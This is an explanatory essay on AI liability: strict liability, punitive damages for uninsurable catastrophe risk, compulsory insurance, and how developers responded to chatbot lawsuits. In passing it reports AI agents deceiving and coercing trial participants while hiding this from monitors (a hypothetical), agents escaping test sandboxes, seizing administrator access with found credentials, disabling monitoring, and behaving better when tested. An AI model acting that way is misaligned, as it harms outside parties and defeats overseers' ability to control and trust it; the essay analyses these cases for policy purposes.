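Weak proof lowers the chance that victims sue and win, which in the earlier calculation reduces the amount the developer will spend on safety. Because suing costs money, victims may not sue even when they have a real chance of winning. Suppose the neighbour lost $1 million and has a 40% chance of winning, but the lawyers and experts would cost $500,000. The claim is worth only $400,000 on average, so the neighbour doesn't sue and the developer pays nothing. If a malfunction rule cut the cost to $150,000 and raised the chance of winning to 60%, the neighbour would sue, and the developer's expected payment would rise from zero to $600,000.

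Developers can influence these numbers. If missing records hurt only the victim's case, a developer can lower its expected payments by logging and testing less, without making its agent any safer. The European presumption of a defect removes some of that advantage, but only when the developer refuses to disclose evidence it has. If the developer never ran a test, it loses the advantage only if the court counts the missing test against it.

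## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance for very large harms

Easier proof would help the factory's neighbour, but it would do little about an accident too large for the developer to pay for. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes three kinds of harm for which damages can't work. Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. A lesser disaster might leave survivors but no working courts. And if an AI system killed a million people, the courts might still work, but the company would go bankrupt and most victims' families would collect almost nothing.

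Insurance doesn't raise the limit by much. Weil says policies top out at around $10 billion, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most a single company can buy at about $20 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $20 billion would cover about 2,000 deaths at that value, though courts tend to award somewhat less per death. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

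### Tigers and dynamite

If your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, or rubble from someone's blasting hits you, they have to pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, uses these examples to introduce strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The second Restatement tells judges to weigh six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
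- how serious the harm would probably be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The third Restatement has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

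The common-usage bar explains why motorists are liable only for negligence. Careful driving still kills people, but nearly everyone drives. The Restatement's commentary also applies the bar to power lines and gas mains because they reach almost every building, even though a single company may run them.

The rule covers only physical harm of the kind that makes the activity so dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a fur farm in Washington state, and the mothers killed their young. The farmer lost because the risks that make blasting so dangerous are flying rock and shock waves, not frightened animals.

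### Would a frontier model qualify?

Weil argues that training and releasing the most advanced models should count as abnormally dangerous, as blasting does. Only a few companies do it, and nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable system safe. A plaintiff could also quote the developers. Anthropic states in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Under strict liability, the court would not have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run. If one company trained a model, a second modified it and a third sold it, the judge would decide which of those steps was abnormally dangerous. A company that took only an ordinary step would be liable only for negligence.

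The common-usage bar is probably the developers' best defence. More than a billion people use AI, so a judge who describes the activity as "running AI agents" will find it common, while one who describes it as "training models that nobody can reliably control" will find it very rare. The first description seems right for the maintenance agent. The second has a better chance with an experimental model that only its developer uses, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, though Hugging Face couldn't use the strict liability rule because it suffered no physical harm.

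Developers could also cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care in maintaining and inspecting the car would have prevented the leak. If Ramakrishnan is right that most serious malfunctions involve a skipped precaution, the same reasoning would require most victims of AI agents to prove negligence. Strict liability would then matter mainly for the accidents that worry Weil most, in which the developer took every precaution that a jury could reasonably expect.

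A legislature could avoid these arguments by writing a statute that lists which models it covers. Weil prefers a statute because developers respond to the liability they expect, and a court can't announce a rule until someone has been hurt and sued.

### Benefits that go to other people

Strict liability can lead to too little AI when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $100 million, bring $150 million of benefits to other people, and cause $120 million of harm. Society would be $130 million better off with the agent, but a strictly liable developer would lose $20 million on it, so it wouldn't release it.

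Under Weil's proposal to subsidise such benefits, a subsidy of a little over $20 million would be enough for the developer to release the agent. The developer would also release it if exempted from liability, but would then have no financial reason to look for ways to reduce the $120 million of harm.

Weil adds that liability suppresses useful AI only if developers can't cheaply make it safer. If a safety check costing $5 million would prevent half the harm, the liable developer would pay for the check and the remaining $60 million in damages and still make $35 million, so no subsidy would be needed.

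The weakness is that someone has to decide which uses deserve a subsidy and how large it should be. Governments already subsidise AI research and data centres, but a tax credit for a data centre supports agents equally whether or not they benefit third parties. Weil accepts that people can reasonably dispute how well existing subsidies are targeted. The objection therefore still has some force for uses whose benefits are real but hard to measure. It is much weaker against making a developer pay for an agent that burns down buildings, because most of the agent's benefits could be had without the fires.

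### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an agent does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse, the developer would pay punitive damages for the risk of the larger harm.

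In Weil's example, an agent running a clinical trial for a risky drug struggles to recruit volunteers. It deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans and the AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants very ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the agent created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

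Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected cost of the harms that nobody could pay for, estimated as of the time when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
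- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If halving the chance of the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If it would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

For the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP/CT is 1/100, and EP/EA is 1 because all the injuries are alike. The result is $20 million.

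The last fraction matters when an agent causes different kinds of harm. Suppose the same agent also made billing errors that cost 100 other people $100,000 each. Preventing the deception would have done a lot to prevent a catastrophe, but fixing the billing errors would not. The EP values below are invented.

| | Deceived participants | Overcharged customers |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages for each person | $100,000 | $100,000 |
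| EP | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| EP divided by the average (0.5) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Punitive damages for each person | $18m | $2m |
| Punitive damages for the whole group | $1.8bn | $200m |

The total is still $2 billion, but most of it now goes to the people whose injuries were the real warning. This also gives them a strong reason to sue. A victim with $100,000 at stake might not find a lawyer willing to take on an AI company, but a victim with $18 million at stake will find several.

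### The ordinary multiplier

Economists have long justified punitive damages on different grounds. If a wrongdoer has to pay only some of the time, courts can correct for this by multiplying the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. Suppose an agent defrauds each victim of $1 million, and only one victim in four discovers the fraud and wins in court. If the court awards that victim $4 million, the developer pays $1 million per fraud on average, which equals the harm.

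The multiplier makes up for harm that happened but that nobody successfully sued over, while Weil's formula adds damages for harm that didn't happen. In the clinical trial, all 100 participants sue and win, so q is 1 and the ordinary multiplier adds nothing. The multiplier also doesn't help with a catastrophe, because a developer that can't pay the original award can't pay a multiple of it either.

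### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to decide whether the risk was 0.0002%, 0.2% or 2%. Weil suggests building the figure from tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If those were 2% and 10%, multiplying them would give 0.2%. Adding up the results for each route would give a lower bound for N, because the evaluators might have missed some routes.

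The second of those chances is the difficult one to estimate. If the developer's expert puts it at one in 10,000 instead of one in ten, N falls from $2 billion to $2 million. The tests may not show which estimate is right, because models sometimes behave better when they detect signs of testing.

Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because developers will respond to the average award they expect. Weil adds that any policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the risk, and a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Seeing the failure is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because the jury has to estimate the risk as it should have looked to the developer on the day of release. The failure helps mainly by showing the experts where to look for evidence that the developer ignored.

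Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects the estimates to be so erratic that developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. This seems the more serious problem, because when two respectable experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, a developer can save almost $2 billion by having the more persuasive expert, which may be easier than aligning its agent.

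### Constitutional limits

Under existing law, a court can usually award punitive damages only if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless or strictly liable would owe none. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop this requirement, and that legislatures certainly do.

Neither can override the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which limits the size of punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW secretly repainted his new car. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's $2 billion award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensatory damages. If a court allowed nine times, the developer would pay $90 million, less than 5% of Weil's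 award.

There is some precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), a company had brought a bogus lawsuit to get out of paying oil and gas royalties. The Supreme Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages and only $19,000 in compensation, and the leading opinion took into account how much the scheme would have cost its victims if it had worked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit, which would include nearly everyone who would die in Weil's catastrophe. The jury may still consider the danger to those people when deciding how badly the defendant behaved.

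The proposal would therefore probably need both legislation and a sympathetic Supreme Court. A statute would help somewhat, because judges compare punitive awards with the civil penalties that legislatures have authorised for similar conduct. Liability has support in both parties, but that doesn't imply support for billion-dollar awards over disasters that didn't occur. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a Democratic bill, the CLAIM Act.

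### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer facing these awards could try to prevent the small incidents that trigger them and leave the large risk alone. Whether this would be profitable depends on how a court measures CT in the formula. Weil defines CT as the harm the developer's conduct was *expected* to cause, but suggests that in practice a court could use the harm the system *actually* caused.

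Suppose that, when the developer released the clinical trial agent, there was a 10% chance that it would deceive people and cause the $10 million of injuries. The developer could have cut that chance to 1% by adding a filter that catches deception in clinical trials. The filter would have changed nothing else about the agent, so the $2 billion risk of catastrophe would have stayed the same.

| How the court measures CT | Chance of the injuries | Punitive damages if they happen | Average punitive payment |
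|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 10% | $2bn | $200m |
| Actual harm | 1% | $2bn | $20m |
| Expected harm | 10% | $20bn | $2bn |
| Expected harm | 1% | $200bn | $2bn |

If courts use the actual harm, the developer is undercharged from the start, and the filter saves it another $180 million without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If they use the expected harm, the filter saves nothing in punitive damages, as Weil intends. But the judgment-proof problem returns whenever warnings are so rare that the developer can't pay the damages, and hardly any company could pay $200 billion. A developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay at most 1% of that, or $500 million, so the filter would save it $1.5 billion.

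Weil replies that the award should depend on how far one precaution reduces both risks, which is the purpose of EP. If a cheap filter can prevent an injury without affecting the risk of catastrophe, that injury should account for little of the punitive damages. This works when the agent also causes injuries that need a deeper fix, because the punitive damages shift to those. But if every injury could be prevented by a cheap filter, EP and EA fall together and the award doesn't change. Weil concedes that punitive damages will deter too little if developers and their insurers are confident that few warning incidents will occur.

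### Making an insurer agree first

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with higher limits for models that have more dangerous abilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at an affordable price or the developer's investors put up enough capital instead.

With insurance, a developer would pay this year for the risk of a lawsuit several years from now. Suppose a developer needs $500 million of cover, and the insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of having to pay the full amount. The expected cost is $10 million, and with 30% added for expenses and profit the premium is $13 million. If better training lowers that estimate to 0.5%, the premium falls to $3.25 million. The developer saves $9.75 million a year whether or not an accident happens, so even managers who avoid thinking about catastrophes have a financial reason to improve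 training.

An insured developer has less to lose from an accident, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's demands more than make up for this. The insurer can't price alignment unless it can tell a well-aligned agent from a badly aligned one. Past claims won't help much, because agents change so quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose instead using test results and questions about an agent's permissions and how closely people supervise it. One safeguard they mention is the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important internal changes.

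Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to price differences between developers and may have to rely on crude measures such as a company's size and industry. Such a premium would discourage a developer from selling its agent so widely, but wouldn't reward it for training the agent better. An insurer could still refuse cover until the developer adopts a particular practice, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in. But insurers have the same reason as plaintiffs' lawyers to concentrate on what they can check, and a login rule, though a good precaution against hackers, restricts the agent without aligning it.

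The design of the requirement would matter a lot. Trout, who works for an AI insurer (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) and so has an interest in the answer, warns against requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accident. Trout expects that insurers would exclude catastrophes from these policies, and that the largest developers would buy them from insurers they own, so no outsider would examine their models. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes and forbid them to insure themselves.

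Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.5% or less for a typical cyber policy, but that little cover would be available much beyond $500 million. The developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer they own jointly. Each would then have a reason to check the others' work, since all of them would pay for one member's disaster. A mutual would also have more reason than competing insurers to fund safety research, because its own members would get most of the benefit.

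If courts keep the negligence standard, however, an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping everyone's standards low, because courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. Trout sees this as a reason to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability.

### What insurers cover now

Most insurance policies were written before AI agents were a concern and don't mention them, so when an agent causes a loss, the insurer and the customer have to argue about whether the policy covers it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly, and US regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusions filed so far, according to Trout and colleagues. A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 policies and exclusions using the insurers' public descriptions, which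 may be more generous than the contracts.

| Policy or exclusion | What it does |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Covers liability for failures of AI agents, up to $50m |
| Armilla | Covers liability for errors by AI models, up to $25m |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Backs a seller's guarantee of how well its model will perform |
| Verisk's standard wording | Lets insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies from January 2026 |
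| W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Removes AI from several kinds of professional and management liability policy |

The exclusions could apply to the factory fire. Verisk's wording defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, and the maintenance agent probably fits that definition. If a jury assigned 40% of the fault to the factory, its insurer might refuse to pay. A company with plenty of money would then have more reason to be careful, because it would bear the loss itself. But if the company was small, the neighbour might collect very little.

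Insurers are most reluctant to cover losses that hit many customers at once, which are the losses that matter most for alignment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through the developers' own services, so one flaw in one model's training could produce thousands of claims in the same week. An insurer can survive 1,000 unrelated fires a year, because it can predict roughly how many there will be, but not 1,000 fires with the same cause. Leung and colleagues found no policy that covers this risk across many customers, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude it for now.

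Some people in the industry think that the exclusions have gone too far. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a market for AI insurance, mainly to speed up companies' adoption of AI. Allen's aim differs from Weil's, and cheap cover from insurers that ask few questions would serve it quite well.

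### The state as last insurer

For losses beyond what private insurers can pay, Trout proposed in 2024 that the government provide the cover and charge developers for it. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power has to take part, and pays a fee for each training run.
2. Every year or so, the government asks a large group of experts, including the developers, how likely various disasters are. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts as a group predicted, which is meant to reward honesty and effort.
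3. The government estimates the cost of each disaster and sets the fees accordingly. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, the fee is $100 million.
4. The money goes towards safety research. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more when several of them support the same one.

The last step funds research that no single developer will pay for because its rivals can copy it. In the earlier example, a method that cost $100 million to develop was worth $30 million to each of five developers. Under Trout's matching formula, if each of the five gave $4 million, the government would add $80 million and the research would go ahead. If one developer gave $20 million alone, the government would add nothing.

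Setting the fee requires the same estimate of catastrophic risk as setting Weil's punitive damages, and requires it before anything has gone wrong. Weil would see this as a drawback, because a jury at least has evidence from an actual failure. But the fee doesn't depend on a warning incident or on the limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, so it avoids the two most serious weaknesses of punitive damages.

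The fee would reward alignment only if it varied with how safely each developer works. Trout suggests basing it on computing power and gives a sample survey question that mentions nothing else about the model. If the survey asked only that kind of question, a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by training a safer one. Trout criticizes American nuclear fees for the same reason, since they depended on a plant's maximum power output.

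*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a more political objection, that when the state backs compensation, the public may bear the losses while the companies keep the profits. Trout's answer is that the public already bears them, because no government could credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster. Developers therefore already have free cover, and a fee would at least make them pay for it. After human extinction, the government couldn't pay a claim either, so the fee would be a tax on the risk rather than insurance. It would be worth charging only if it made the developer reduce that risk.

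## How developers respond to lawsuits

Compulsory insurance and fees for catastrophic risk are still proposals, but families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024. The companies' actions after being sued are the most direct evidence of how AI developers respond to liability. This evidence is weak because few of the suits concern agents, and the companies were also under pressure from journalists, regulators and customers.

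A developer that fears lawsuits can train its model differently, which changes what the model tends to do. The developer can also add filters and monitoring, or limit who may use the model and what the model can access. Or it can leave the model unchanged and write its contracts so that someone else bears the loss.

### Character.AI and the Garcia suit

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, about eight months after her son died. On the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes another new feature, which responds to keywords related to suicide. Character.AI can't have built all this in a day, so it must have started before Garcia sued. Perhaps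 it knew a lawsuit or a newspaper story was coming.

By December 2024, Character.AI faced a second lawsuit. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company had spent the previous month developing a separate model for teenagers, meant to avoid sensitive or suggestive content. This is one of the few changes after a lawsuit that look like alignment work, because the company seems to have changed how the model responds instead of only blocking some of its answers.

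In May 2025 the judge let Garcia's design-defect claim against Character.AI proceed. On 29 October the company announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. Fortune (2025) reported that the ban would take effect by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit until then and a new age-checking system. The ban covered the age group whose families were suing, but adults kept their access and the ban didn't require any improvement in the chatbots' behavior.

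It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. When Character.AI announced the ban, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits, and it cited no safety research of its own, as Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out. Its silence about the suits proves little, because a defendant that credits a lawsuit with improving its product comes close to admitting that the product was flawed. But there are other plausible explanations for the ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating how chatbots affect children. A bill to ban AI companions for minors had also reached the Senate that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. A company that expects Congress to outlaw its product for teenagers might stop offering it to them even if no one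 could sue.

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed the suit that month and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The filings contained no admission of liability, and neither side disclosed the terms (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

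The secrecy weakens deterrence. To compare the cost of prevention with the cost of a lawsuit, a developer has to know roughly what a lawsuit costs, and other developers learned no figure from the best-known AI case so far.

### OpenAI and the Raine suit

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" to their 16-year-old son. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for his death and says that he already had a mental illness.

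OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the suit, and in the autumn it updated ChatGPT to respond better to users in distress. On 18 December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) attributes the principles to expert guidance and developmental science.

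The new principles change what OpenAI intends its models to do. OpenAI still has to train the models to follow them, and publishing the principles doesn't show how well that training worked. OpenAI published them while several families were suing it, even though plaintiffs could cite them against the company.

As with Character.AI, there are other explanations, including the FTC's investigation and parents' concerns. OpenAI also reaffirmed that autumn that it would let adults generate erotic content, so it was not trying to minimise legal risk everywhere. The two policies still make sense together, because once OpenAI can tell teenagers from adults, it can restrict the users who expose it to the worst lawsuits and relax the rules for everyone else.

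In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which don't allow minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. Developers use terms like these to try to shift the loss to the user. The terms wouldn't help a developer defend against a claim by the factory's neighbour, who never agreed to them.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

By November 2026, OpenAI was adding isolated test environments, internet limits and monitoring. These measures make it harder for agents to get out, but they don't make the agents less inclined to try. The monitoring may also be weaker than it sounds. Johnson reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

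Liability probably wasn't the main reason for these changes. The attack had humiliated OpenAI, and customers had reason to wonder what its agents might do to them. OpenAI also had its own systems to protect. The California Attorney General alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the company's infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. A company in that position would tighten its test environments even if Hugging Face had no legal claim.

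### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market debut on 26 October 2026. The discussion of risks takes up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns that its agents could lead to claims for negligence, product liability and failure to warn, and that it is not settled whether AI is a product or a service (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

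Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes an earlier version in which Anthropic named misalignment as one factor that could make autonomous agents more harmful. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic also told investors it was unsure how far its contracts would protect it.

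These warnings in Anthropic's prospectus show that the company's leaders know about liability for agents, which they must if it is to affect their decisions. The length of the warnings doesn't show how much Anthropic expects to pay, because shareholders can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list every risk they can think of.

Anthropic also describes its response to an accident in which four of its models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. This happened because a mistake in cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environments connected to the internet. In one case, a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system, and viewed one person's personal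 data. Anthropic has since suspended some of its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks during training.

Anthropic delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. The company had reason to do this even without the threat of lawsuits, since a thief would be taking its most valuable property.

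Almazora also reports that Anthropic, which sells a version of Claude to financial advisers, emphasises that people must still review and approve investment recommendations and messages to clients. A reviewer can catch Claude's mistakes, and Anthropic can blame the reviewer for any that get through. But financial advice is regulated, so advisers would probably have to check Claude's work anyway.

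### Mostly restrictions

| Kind of change | Examples | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Character.AI's model for teenagers (December 2024); OpenAI's principles for teenagers, if it trains on them (December 2025) | News coverage, parents, the FTC |
| Filters and monitoring | Character.AI's detection of suicide-related keywords (October 2024); OpenAI's extra monitoring of tests (2026) | News coverage; OpenAI's need to protect its own systems |
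| Limits on use and access | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors (November 2025); OpenAI's parental controls (September 2025) and internet restrictions (2026); Anthropic's suspended tests (2026) | The Senate bill, the FTC, worried customers, the wish to avoid another accident |
| Terms of use | OpenAI's rule on parental consent, which it cited in court (November 2025); human approval of Claude's financial work (2026) | Ordinary legal caution, financial regulation |

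Most of these changes restrict a model without retraining it, as one would expect if developers choose the cheapest fix. Another interpretation of Character.AI's history is that the company tried to make its chatbots safe for teenagers, found that it couldn't do so reliably, and gave up. That would be a reasonable response to liability, but it wouldn't improve alignment.

No study has yet isolated the effect of liability on developers' behavior. Researchers have only a few companies to compare, and each tends to face lawsuits, news stories and investigations at about the same time. Researchers could study what developers do after important court rulings, which change the damages developers can expect without revealing any new harm. But there have been very few such rulings.

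Lawsuits create publicity, so publicity isn't a completely separate explanation either. Ramakrishnan cites several studies which found that reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they have to pay. If that is true of AI companies, a suit can change their behaviour even when the award is small or secret.

### Reasons not to look

A developer can fix only the problems it knows about, and liability gives it a reason not to look for them. In a 1997 article on toxic products, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that the rules on causation encourage manufacturers to remain ignorant. The victim has to prove that the product can cause the illness, and there may be no proof if the manufacturer never studied the question.

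Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about AI. A developer that tests its models can cite the tests as evidence of care, as OpenAI has done in the Raine case. But a plaintiff can also use the results to help show what caused an injury and that the company knew about the danger, which could justify punitive damages.

Suppose the maintenance agent does tend to silence alarms, the resulting fires will cause $100 million in damage, and retraining the agent for $40 million would prevent the fires. The chances of winning given below are invented.

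| What the developer does | Chance that victims win | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 20% | $20m |
| Tests, finds the problem and sells the agent anyway | 80% | $80m |
| Tests, finds the problem and retrains the agent | No fires | $40m |

Liability gives a developer that knows about the problem a reason to retrain, because retraining costs less than paying the victims. But not testing for the problem in the first place costs the developer even less. A court could change this by treating the failure to test as carelessness. If that raised the victims' chance of winning above 40%, testing and retraining would become the cheapest choice (ignoring the cost of the test).

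The problem may be worse for AI than for other products. Regulators can require makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test their products or disclose dangers, but Ramakrishnan notes that AI developers face no comparable regime. Ramakrishnan doesn't think AI developers care only about money, but considers it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer need internal records to prove carelessness, but evidence that the agent caused the injury would become more damaging because victims would need little else to win. Juries could still use the internal records when deciding on punitive damages.

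Testing agents can also injure outsiders, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both discovered. A developer can therefore reduce its liability by testing less, even if no plaintiff would ever have seen the results. Anthropic's suspended tests could be an example, though the company may want to make them safer before resuming them. If it doesn't resume them, it will know less about what its next models can do.

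Developers still publish a lot that plaintiffs could use. Anthropic has published how often its models misused credentials in a weakened sandbox, and OpenAI disclosed in October, with lawsuits pending, that its agents had disabled monitoring. Candour presumably helps developers win customers' trust and hire safety researchers. The fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't stop all testing or disclosure, but it could be stopping some. Outsiders can't rule this out because they can't see the tests that a developer decided not to run.

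### A developer with nothing left to lose

Liability can also make a company more reckless after an accident. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has caused a disaster and expects to owe $20 billion when the case ends in three years. If it is careful until then, it will still lose everything. It could instead rush out a new agent that has a 10% chance of earning $30 billion and a 90% chance of causing a second disaster. If the gamble succeeds, the developer can pay its victims and keep $15 billion. If it fails, the developer loses only the $5 billion it was going to lose anyway.

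A developer facing a lawsuit that could bankrupt it may take bigger risks because it has little left to lose. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries about it because AI companies are already racing one another, and one in financial trouble might race even faster. A negligence rule helps somewhat, because the developer may still hope to win the first case, and a second reckless release would look terrible to the jury. An injunction would help more, since it could stop the release.

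### What lawsuits bring out

Lawsuits can also reveal information. In a 2022 article, the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence suits do this particularly well. The plaintiff has to show what the company did wrong, so their lawyers investigate the company's precautions and internal discussions. Ramakrishnan cites a study of the car industry which found that private lawyers' investigations helped start recalls.

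In the Raine complaint, the family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Plaintiffs in other suits have made similar claims. First County Bank, for example, alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release through a joint safety board despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

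Plaintiffs write their complaints before they can demand the company's documents, so the suits hadn't yet forced OpenAI to reveal anything. The *Washington Post* had reported in July 2024, over a year before the Raines sued, that OpenAI compressed the model's safety testing into a week. The Raines' suit drew more attention to the story and gave their lawyers a chance to obtain the records behind it. A settlement can end that chance, and whatever Garcia's lawyers had learned about Character.AI by January 2026 will probably stay private.

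California's dispute with OpenAI supports both sides. Without legal pressure, the public might never have learned that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. But if OpenAI withheld the details of those incidents, as the Attorney General alleges, the threat of liability may have made it more secretive just when other developers needed those details to avoid the same mistakes.

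Jacob and Shapira's argument is therefore compatible with Wagner's. Lawsuits are fairly good at exposing decisions that somebody wrote down, but they can't produce the results of a test nobody ran at the time. The plaintiff's expert may be able to run the test later, but only after someone has been hurt.

### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would make it costlier for developers not to investigate:

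- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the incident, or hadn't taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it hadn't employed competent, independent outsiders to look periodically for that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, the officers and directors of a developer that hadn't employed such outsiders would be personally liable.
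- Also after a catastrophe, a developer would face penalties or extra damages, and its officers and directors personal liability, if it had omitted a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the harm.

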